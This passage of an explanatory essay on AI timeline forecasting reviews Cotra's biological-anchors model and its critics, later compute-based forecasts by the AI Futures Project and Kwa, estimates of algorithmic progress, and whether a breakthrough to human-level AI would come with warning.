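These assumptions allow a rough calculation by hand. Judging by AlphaStar's cost, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. If the largest run costs $1 billion in 2025 and the US economy grows by 3% a year, the largest affordable run rises from about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to 2 × 10^32 in 2050 and 2 × 10^35 in 2100. The last column of the table shows when the largest affordable run overtakes each falling requirement.

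| Hypothesis | Probability | Median requirement in 2020, FLOP | Lowest it can fall | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 10^26 | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 10^29 | 2035 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 10^34 | 2063 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 10^36 | After 2100 |
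| More than any of these | 10% | – | – | After 2100 |

The overall median is later than 2044, although the first four rows add up to 65%, because each date applies only to the middle of its hypothesis. Cotra spread every hypothesis over several orders of magnitude. In 2044 a project could afford only about half of the amounts that the medium-horizon hypothesis allows for, so only about half of its 30% counts by then. Her full calculation gives a 10% chance that the computation is affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

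The evolution anchor alone gives a much later date. In the hand calculation, the largest affordable run in 2100 is about a fifth of the 10^36 FLOP that the search would still need. But Cotra's range for this hypothesis is very wide, with a long tail towards smaller amounts, so the chance of affording the search by 2100 is only a little below 50%. The result also depends on the two ceilings. Without the assumed fall of five orders of magnitude in the requirement, the largest affordable run would be too small by a factor of about 500,000.

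### Why treat the affordable date as the arrival date?

Cotra's calculation gives the date when a project could pay for the computation. She reads it as a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, which makes sense only if computing power is the main thing developers lack. Epoch AI's guide offers some support for that assumption. Researchers proposed many of today's successful neural-network methods decades ago, but the methods could not compete until there was enough computing power to train them. Market incentives also matter, because a company that could make enormous profits by training a transformative system is unlikely to wait long once it can afford to.

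The date could still be too early, because developers may lack something besides computing power, or too late, because they may find a shortcut. In his lay guide to the model, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and writes the blog Cold Takes, thinks it may prove too difficult to let a system practise the hardest tasks a huge number of times. He also notes that weaker AI systems might earn enough money, or help enough with research, to bring the large run forward.

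Cotra expected the delays to matter more at first and the shortcuts later. She thinks the model is probably too optimistic about the next few years and too pessimistic about dates more than 50 years away, so it is most useful in between. That is sensible, but it means the evolution anchor's date is not really a prediction. Researchers would have decades to find a search that needs less compute before anyone could run one on that scale. Karnofsky thinks the whole forecast is more likely to be too late than too early, although his own dates are similar.

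### What the forecast got wrong

Cotra posted the model in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". Her own view in 2020 was close to the model's result, with about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of 2050, as she recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). In that update she moved the median to 2040.

Scott Alexander revisited the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's comparison of Cotra's inputs, and those of a later model by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation, but they ignored that developers would also run their training for longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, whereas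 the data suggest a factor of three.

Cotra and Davidson expected the product of all these trends, which forecasters call effective compute, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Crox estimates 10.7-fold, with physical computing power alone contributing a factor of 3.6. If transformative AI needs 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest system of 2020, the gap closes in 22 years at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

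Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers. The study found that the required computation halved every 16 months, and she assumed a slower rate because a transformative task would be harder. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. In 2022, the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn noticed that she had also entered the pace of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices as single numbers rather than ranges. The model therefore left out one of its largest sources of uncertainty and assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical.

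He is too generous in concluding that almost everything else in the model was right. Nobody has built a transformative system, so nobody knows how much computation it takes to train one. The record so far supports Cotra's method of adding up trends, though one of the trends was much too slow. But it provides little evidence about whether 3 × 10^34 FLOP was a good guess for the requirement.

### Yudkowsky's objection

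Yudkowsky attacked the compute requirement in his 2021 essay. He argued that the computation needed to build an AI depends on what researchers know, and that we cannot learn what they will know in 2040 by studying the brain. For instance, a forecaster who had studied Kasparov's brain to find out how much hardware champion-level chess needs would have missed the improvement from Deep Blue to Stockfish.

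Cotra's model allows for such progress, but only as a steady decline in the compute requirement that stops after two to five orders of magnitude. By Alexander's account, Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI to make the whole calculation irrelevant, just as no budget could have bought an aeroplane in 1900 but people were building them by 1920. He also thought the forecast was too late, because if existing methods would not work until the 2050s, researchers had 30 years to find better ones, and some of them would probably succeed.

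He also objected to the date itself. Platt's Law is the generalisation that people who forecast strong AI always place it about 30 years ahead. Cotra's model, published in 2020, gave 2052. Scene Wiki's *Bio Anchors* quotes Alexander on the suspicion that forecasters adjust their numbers, perhaps without noticing, until they reach a date that sounds respectable. Yudkowsky gave few dates of his own, but Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan an even-odds bet on 2030.

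In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that he uses the model to inform his view of the date and does not expect it to produce a date by itself. Platt's Law did not sway him much, because the earlier forecasts that Yudkowsky compared with Cotra's did not seem bad to him next to the alternatives at the time. In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific criticisms of the model but defends it as a way to set limits on the date.

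This defence works for the evolution anchor, apart from the doubts about simulated environments and luck, because new discoveries can only reduce the compute that search needs. But Cotra puts 65% of her probability on the neural-network hypotheses, which do not describe anything that has ever produced intelligence. They take only the size of the network from the brain. The amount of training is extrapolated from trends in machine learning, and the choice of horizon alone changes it by about seven orders of magnitude. The resulting estimates depend on the methods of 2020, and new methods could overturn them as Yudkowsky described. The median of 2052 is also a best guess, which is a stronger claim than an upper limit.

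Events since then have supported each side on a different point. Alexander sees no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected, because most progress has come from larger training runs and steadily better algorithms. But he agrees that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to him, argues that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method still stands, because estimating the required computation was the hard part and Cotra's estimate was badly wrong.

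Kokotajlo recalls replacing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet with the one he believed and getting a median of about 2030. He says playing with the model changed his mind. A critic asked why he did not admit that the intuition comes first, if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050. The objection has some merit, but the spreadsheet at least shows which numbers two people disagree about. One of these was the pace of algorithmic progress, which researchers could measure.

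### Measured trends in place of the brain

Davidson's model kept Cotra's biological estimate of the compute requirement but added a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of later systems as they become able to do more of AI research. Alexander reports that this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project went further and stopped using the brain to estimate the compute requirement. They explain in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that the performance of existing systems is now better evidence. They measure performance by METR's time horizon, which is the length of programming task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. They extend the trend in time horizons, choose the horizon at which they think a system could do all of a company's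 coding, and estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon.

The simplest version of this needs only the doubling time. Suppose the best system has a horizon of five hours, replacing the programmers requires a horizon of 2,000 hours (about a working year), and the horizon doubles every four months. The horizon has to double 8.6 times, which takes a little under three years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total falls to two years, and if each takes 10% longer, it rises to more than four.

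The AI Futures team think the doublings will probably get faster. Their reason is that systems which outperform people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and steady doubling never gets there. In the example, doublings that each take 10% less time would reach an infinite horizon after 40 months. Their model also allows for a slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, and for the help that AI gives to its own developers. It has three stages:

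- In the first, AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an "Automated Coder", which could replace a leading project's entire coding staff.
- In the second, AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The stage ends with a system that matches the best human researcher and can do all of the research on AI software.
- In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. In some simulations it goes far beyond human ability within months, while in others it runs out of easy improvements and has to wait for more computing power.

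Faster coding speeds up only part of the research, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. If coding takes half of their time and becomes instantaneous, the work goes at most twice as fast. The length of the second stage therefore depends heavily on how good AI's research taste already is when the first stage ends.

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 because the model leaves out shortages of training data and might contain mistakes. He gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085. The team's previous model, from April 2025, had put full automation of coding three to five years earlier. The change came mostly from modeling how AI speeds up research differently, and less from new evidence about AI. The starting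 point is now a measurement, but the date still depends a good deal on choices that nobody has been able to test.

### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa thought the AI Futures model was too complicated and too sensitive to the time horizon. It has 33 parameters, and he found that the one for whether doublings get easier could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has eight parameters and does not use the time horizon. He predicts f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do, from effective compute:

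f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

C is computing power, S is software efficiency, and their product is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The constant v determines how quickly greater ability turns into automation.

The second equation gives the speed at which software improves:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, who work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI can do half the tasks (f = 50%), each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when f is 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power contribute. The larger β is, the harder further improvements become as the software gets better.

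The first equation alone gives a rough date. Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. At the middle of that range, 37.5%, f / (1 − f) is 0.6. At 99% automation it is 99, so it has to grow 165-fold. His range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, with a midpoint of 2.85, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. He assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software improves fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, the required growth takes 5.7 years and ends in the autumn of 2031. With the lowest value of 1/v it ends around the start of 2029, and with the highest in 2034.

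In Kwa's simulations, automation speeds up research, while slower growth in computing power and the rising difficulty of improving software hold it back. The median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 later in the same note. Both are close to the date from the hand calculation, which includes no feedback. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the current growth of effective compute and how much of it is needed to automate each further share of the work, which Kwa also names as the main uncertainties.

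Neither number is well measured. Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around, and he spent about 15 hours on the project. He thinks it is probably impossible to test the model against the past, which is the usual check, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The ranges are also narrower than the real uncertainty. If software improved threefold a year, the rate Crox took from Epoch AI, and everything else stayed the same, effective compute would grow about eightfold a year and the hand calculation would give a date in early 2033.

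The newer dates also refer to different achievements. Cotra forecast AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures team's first milestone covers only coding, and Kwa's covers only AI research. A system could reach both milestones and still be worse than people at many other kinds of work, so neither date forecasts human-level AI. Kwa argues that automation on this scale would be transformative, because in most of his simulations AI research produces 300 to 3,000 times as much by 2035.

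He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless people slow AI down deliberately or progress "hits a wall". He uses "wall" to mean that computing power and research staff grow more slowly from about 2030, nobody finds a better design for AI systems, and companies run out of useful new ways to spend their resources. This second exception is large because it would include a missing idea of the kind Sandberg described, which more computing power does not supply. All these models assume that enough effective compute produces the ability, so they cannot be used to estimate the probability that this assumption is false.

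## Can AI be found without repeating evolution's search?

Developers already skip most of evolution's search. The largest training run known by September 2025 used about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's figure for evolution, yet systems trained on that scale write essays and computer programs, which no animals except humans can do. Their abilities come mainly from gradient descent, which calculates how to change each parameter instead of guessing, and from the enormous amount of text people have written. It is less clear whether these methods can produce human-level AI, and how quickly the computation needed for the remaining search will fall.

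### Gradient descent and mutation

Suppose a program predicts how many minutes a bus journey takes. It multiplies the number of miles by one weight and the number of stops by another, then adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so it predicts 3 minutes for a two-mile journey with one stop. The bus actually took 10.

A search by mutation changes the weights at random. If it raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1, the prediction becomes 4 minutes, which is slightly better. The opposite change gives 2 minutes, which is worse. The search has to run the program again to test each change.

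Gradient descent calculates the direction first. The squared error is

(2 × w1 + w2 − 10)^2

which is 49 at the start. Calculus gives its slope for each weight: −28 for w1 and −14 for w2. The minus signs mean that raising either weight reduces the error, and w1 matters twice as much because the journey has two miles and only one stop. If the computer moves each weight by 0.05 times its slope, in the direction that reduces the error, the weights become 2.4 and 1.7. The program now predicts 6.5 minutes, so a single step has halved the miss.

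Guessing is not much worse than gradient descent when a program has two weights, but when it has thousands, almost every random change points nearly at right angles to the useful direction. In the simplest case to analyse, the error is the squared distance from the best setting of N weights. A search that tries one mutation at a time, with the best possible step size, then reduces the error by a fraction of about 0.4/N per trial, so it needs about 1.7 × N trials to halve it. For a draughts program with 10,000 weights, that is 17,000 trials. Gradient descent can halve the error in one step, which takes about as much computation as running the program three times, however many weights there are. It therefore needs about 6,000 times less computation for the draughts program, and would need about 600 million times less for a network with a billion weights.

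Real networks are harder to train than this, and gradient descent takes many steps on them. It also needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights. A win or a loss at draughts does not change smoothly, so the computer has to estimate the slope from many games, and a test that takes years to give a result still slows the search. Most importantly, gradient descent only adjusts the weights of a design that somebody has already chosen, whereas evolution had to find the design of the brain as well. AI researchers find designs through trial and error, and the usual figures for training compute leave out that search.

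### Learning from what people have written

The text that a language model learns from preserves results of earlier computation by human brains. About 10^11 people have ever lived. If each person's brain performed 10^24 FLOP while they were growing up, as Cotra estimates, their learning took about 10^35 FLOP in total. Developers can use some of the results without repeating that computation.

AI companies save computation in a similar way through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger language model's abilities with 3% of its training computation. Developers usually count only the smaller model's computation, so distillation looks like a better algorithm even though much of the computation went into training the larger model. Training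 on human text resembles distillation, with people in place of the larger model.

One view is that training on human writing makes evolution's search unnecessary. Evolution had to produce creatures that could reason and use language without examples to copy. A model can learn from examples of both, and it gets hundreds of pieces of feedback from a single page, while natural selection gets one from an animal's life. The abilities of existing systems are good evidence for this view.

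The opposing view is that text replaces only part of evolution's search, because the main thing evolution produced was a brain that learns a lot from little experience, and a model does not acquire that ability by training on what people have written. A child may hear 10^8 words in ten years, while developers train large models on more than 10^13. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data, and thinks developers have mostly given them broader and better data instead. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that if it took 10^28 FLOP to train an AI that could automate AI research, training would have to become about 10,000 times as efficient to match human learning.

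The disagreement matters most for work that nobody has written down, because models have no examples of it to copy. This includes discoveries that no one has made yet and the way most people do their jobs. Developers partly get around this by having models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it.

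The opposing view is probably right about how models learn, but that does not mean developers need anything like 10^41 FLOP. A system could do a scientist's work without learning as efficiently as a scientist if it had enough data or practice. If it does need to learn that efficiently, nobody knows how large a search it would take to find the method. The success of language models shows that developers can skip much of evolution's work, but not whether they can skip all of it.

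### Evolutionary search with trained models

Researchers still use evolutionary search, but they now usually start it from a trained model. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, the user supplies a program and a way to score it. A language model reads some of the best versions so far and proposes changes to the code, which serve as the mutations. The system scores the new versions and keeps the best for the next round.

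AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice requires. DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a faster way to run one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models, which shortened their training by 1%.

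AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions. The language model was trained on a great deal of code, so it proposes fewer changes that are bound to fail. This makes it practical to use more computer time on each test, up to about 100 hours. ShinkaEvolve, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in September 2025, needed only about 150 proposals to improve on the best known way to pack 26 circles into a square. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, also uses gradient descent to train the language model on the results during the search. Its developers reported new records in mathematics and in writing fast code for graphics chips, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

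Another group of methods, called evolution strategies, mutates the parameters of the model itself. The computer makes many slightly different copies of a network, scores each one, and moves the original towards the copies that did well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies per step to train language models with billions of parameters. Their method scored higher than the standard reinforcement learning methods they compared it with on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

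Thirty copies are enough, although the calculation for the simple case suggests that a network of this size would need billions of trials. This is probably because a trained model already has most of the abilities the task requires, so relatively few directions of change matter. In early 2026, Abdi and colleagues found that evolution strategies performed nearly as well as a standard method on mathematics and reasoning with similar compute, but made the models lose much more of their previous ability.

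These results show that evolutionary search is useful for improving systems that already got most of their abilities from gradient descent and human text. They do not test whether it can find intelligence from nothing. One partial exception is EGGROLL, a method from late 2025 that greatly reduces the computation needed to run large populations of networks. Its developers used it to train a small language model from random parameters, with populations of up to 262,144. But they chose the network's design and scored it on text people had written, so even this search was far from a rerun of evolution.

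### How fast does the requirement fall?

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used data on about 230 language models to estimate how performance depends on a model's size, training data and date. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. After an update to the data, the uncertainty range is 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

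Their calculation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly untrue. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could therefore be as low as a ninth of the estimate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of sixfold. They first combined the results of 38 tests to give every model a capability score, C, on a single scale. They then assumed that

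C = k × ln F + b

where F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the benefit from more compute, and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each generation were trained in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of

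e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The result depends heavily on k. If extra compute helps less, better software has to explain more of the improvement. LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold annual fall and LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no fall at all to fiftyfold. Each generation supplied only four models, and the researchers could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got the highest figures, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, he tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was about 60-fold, but individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.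 His overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

The method is sensitive to a few unusual models. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the requirement would fall 244-million-fold in a year. A critic of Scher's post suspected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with extra compute, had raised the average. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44-fold, with the median unchanged. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers may tune newer models to do well on the tests. Counting only training compute also leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer a question.

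The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a large body of text, while Scher includes the later stages that make it more capable. He also measures catch-up, which is how much less compute other developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Those developers know the level can be reached, and they can train on the first system's outputs. The first developer to build a human-level system will have neither advantage, so catch-up figures are a poor guide to when that system will arrive. They are more useful for predicting how soon others could build one too.

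Estimates also depend on the choice of target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that an earlier estimate for image classifiers could change about tenfold depending on whether the target was easy or hard. Older methods can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so newer methods seem to save little, but older methods may need an absurd amount to reach a hard one. In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

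### Where the savings come from

A tenfold annual fall would make software a million times as efficient in six years. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the modest differences in design between GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Some of the improvement must come from something other than design, and better data is one likely source, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

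Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models with different combinations of published training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP per model, the newest text collection cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or only about 15 over six years. They warn that larger models may benefit less from carefully selected text, and that the benefits of many improvements in method appear only in large training runs. They also measured performance on fairly easy tests.

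Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that how much compute better algorithms save depends on the scale of the training run. They compared the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced after 2017. In small experiments, a modern transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM to reach an easy target, and about a 29th as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023, the change from LSTMs to early transformers alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better way to divide compute between larger networks and more text cut it by a further factor of 3.7, and all the other changes they counted by 2.6. Together, these changes reduced the compute needed by a factor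 of about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

After the transformer was invented, developers used it in larger and larger training runs, where its advantage over the LSTM was greater. A measurement that uses the LSTM as its baseline therefore shows continuing progress, even though the transformer did not become a better algorithm each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one sequence of future transformers would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

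This result relies on extrapolating from networks with at most 29 million parameters to more than 10,000 times the compute of the largest experiment. The 2024 study attributed only about 20% of all progress, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% to it. Better data also explains more easily than scale why capabilities kept improving in a year when, according to Ho, training compute grew little.

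OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy later matched its performance for $73 with a model called nanochat, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that hardware became 6 times cheaper, learning algorithms 5 times better and data 8 times better, and that tuning the program to the hardware multiplied the savings by another 2.5. This split is a guess by a writer who has never trained a language model, but it illustrates how the cost can fall a lot with only a modest improvement in the learning algorithm.

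The last column of the table shows how long each rate would take to cut a compute requirement by five orders of magnitude, the largest reduction Cotra allowed for evolution.

| Estimate | What it covers | Annual fall in required compute | Years to fall 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 26 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected changes in method, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 16 |
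| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 6 |
| Ho's personal best guess | All training | 10-fold | 5 |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 3 to 4 |

All of these rates come from language models. Applying them to a rerun of evolution assumes that the same kinds of improvement would help there, but better training text would not help a search that starts with simulated worms. Gains from selecting the best parts of the internet will also run out eventually. For forecasting when a system trained by current methods will arrive, rates between threefold and tenfold seem most reasonable, though the evidence is too weak to rule out much slower progress.

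### New chess programs on old computers

Chess shows more clearly what better software can do with old hardware, because anyone can run a modern program on an old machine. *Measuring hardware overhang* reported that Stockfish on a personal computer from 1994 plays about as well as Deep Blue did in 1997. The version of Stockfish in that experiment dates from 2016, 22 years after the computer. An ordinary desktop computer running the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, sooner than that, in 2006, but desktop computers were by then far faster than those of 1994.

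Paul Christiano, who commissioned some of the later chess experiments, used them to compare progress in software and hardware. His benchmark was Fritz, the program that won the world computer chess championship in 1995. A team could have won that year with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on compute if it had modern software, or less than a thousandth if it had modern hardware and the old software. By this measure, hardware had improved much more than software.

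But if the target is the 2015 level of play, software seems far more important. The programs of 1995 barely benefit from that much extra hardware, so no realistic amount of compute would bring them up to that level. The estimates for AI have the same problem, because a single number for algorithmic progress is meaningful only for a particular target and amount of compute.

The old computer also couldn't have done much to find the program. Programmers improved Stockfish by having different versions play huge numbers of games against each other, which took more computing power than anyone could have afforded in 1994.

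### Do better algorithms need better hardware?

A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* thinks people often misread experiments that run new software on old machines. These experiments show what the software can do, but not whether anyone would have invented it without cheaper computers. The commenter argues that if compute had stayed expensive, researchers would never have run many of the trials behind the new algorithms. Hanson likewise suggested that algorithms in many fields have improved about as fast as hardware because better hardware caused the improvement.

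Shulman made a related argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Computing power for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so he thinks hardware accounts for more of the progress, especially if that includes software researchers developed to exploit new hardware. The computer scientist Vanessa Kosoy doubted that older kinds of algorithm could match AlphaGo or GPT-3 with any reasonable amount of extra compute. Another participant answered that each algorithm benefits from extra compute only up to a point, and that new ones mainly raise that point. Shulman and Kosoy can therefore both be right, since the new algorithms were necessary but of little use until there was enough hardware to exploit them.

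Gundlach and colleagues argue that if most savings appear only in large training runs, a limit on the growth of compute would also slow the improvement of software. The limit would make good ideas harder to recognise, because a method that would be valuable at full scale may show little benefit in a small test. Epoch AI also cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on methods that look good in small tests but fail in large ones.

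Davidson and Houlden are more optimistic about what software could achieve alone. They imagine an AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while the company's computing power stays fixed. Better software makes the AI a better researcher, which leads to still better software. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends mainly on whether doubling all the research done so far would more than double the software's efficiency. They estimate that each doubling of research produces between 0.4 and 3.6 doublings of efficiency, with a median of 1.2. In their simulations, the AI has about a 60% chance of achieving more than three years' worth of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of achieving more than ten years' worth.

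Ho objects that calculations of this kind give researchers credit for gains that came from larger training runs. Correcting this would lower the estimated returns to research and make a runaway acceleration less likely. But the calculations also often assume that software improves only threefold a year, which is an error in the other direction. After considering both, Ho finds such an acceleration less likely than before, but still possible. AI researchers might discover methods that work well without more compute, though this raises the question of why people have not already found them. Compute may also limit progress less if progress comes mainly from better data. Patel and Han credit the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that automated researchers could improve data by testing many versions of it, much as people do now.

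The evidence suggests that software progress depends partly on hardware, but doesn't show how much. Forecasts are sensitive to this because they usually add the growth in affordable compute to the gains from better software. Suppose a project needs 12 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, its computing power grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and better software adds another 0.5. The wait is about 11 years. If money runs short and computing power grows by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the wait rises to about 17 years if software keeps improving at the same rate, and to about 33 if software progress slows in the same proportion as hardware growth.

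## Would a breakthrough give warning before it came?

A forecaster can calculate a wait of 11 or 33 years only if people can measure progress. If the last obstacle is an idea that nobody has had yet, the measurements might look much the same two years before the idea as fifty years before it. Whether anyone would foresee human-level AI depends on what is still missing and how well people interpret the evidence.

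### Smoke and fire alarms

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky attributes this to people looking to each other to find out whether something is an emergency, and not wanting to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment.

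Yudkowsky expects ambiguous signs before human-level AI, but no clear signal that would get people to agree it is near. Researchers judge how far away it is by how hard it would be to build with their present knowledge and tools, and not knowing how to build something feels the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two. Those tools also improve quickly. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. The date also depends on what the best-informed project knows, and most researchers don't have that knowledge.

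Milestones are hard to interpret because reaching one teaches us about the milestone as well as about AI. People once thought that a chess champion would need something like general intelligence. When Deep Blue won, they mostly learned that chess didn't require it. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's success at Go was more significant because its methods were more general, but he couldn't say how many years' notice it gave, since he would have to watch a thousand Earths go through the same events to know.

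He also doubts that confident long-range forecasts rest on any model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that human-level AI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named Winograd schemas, puzzles in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50% to 60%, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80% or 90% within two years. The prediction seems to have held, but it would have failed with a slightly longer deadline, because Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported a score of about 90% later in 2019.

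A survey of 352 researchers gives firmer evidence. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a date 44 years away. Others were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and they gave a date 121 years away. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first.

### Did anyone see flight and fission coming?

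Yudkowsky's historical examples are mostly accurate, but they don't show that the breakthroughs came without warning. Wilbur Wright said in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, so the story depends on his memory. In 1901 the brothers had just come home from trials of a glider that produced much less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and by October 1902 they had a glider they could control. They made their first powered flight in December 1903, so for the last 14 months they had good reason to think they were close.

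In October 1903, after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, a rival of the Wright brothers, fell into the Potomac, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years. Langley had flown an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile in 1896, a sign of progress that the newspaper misread.

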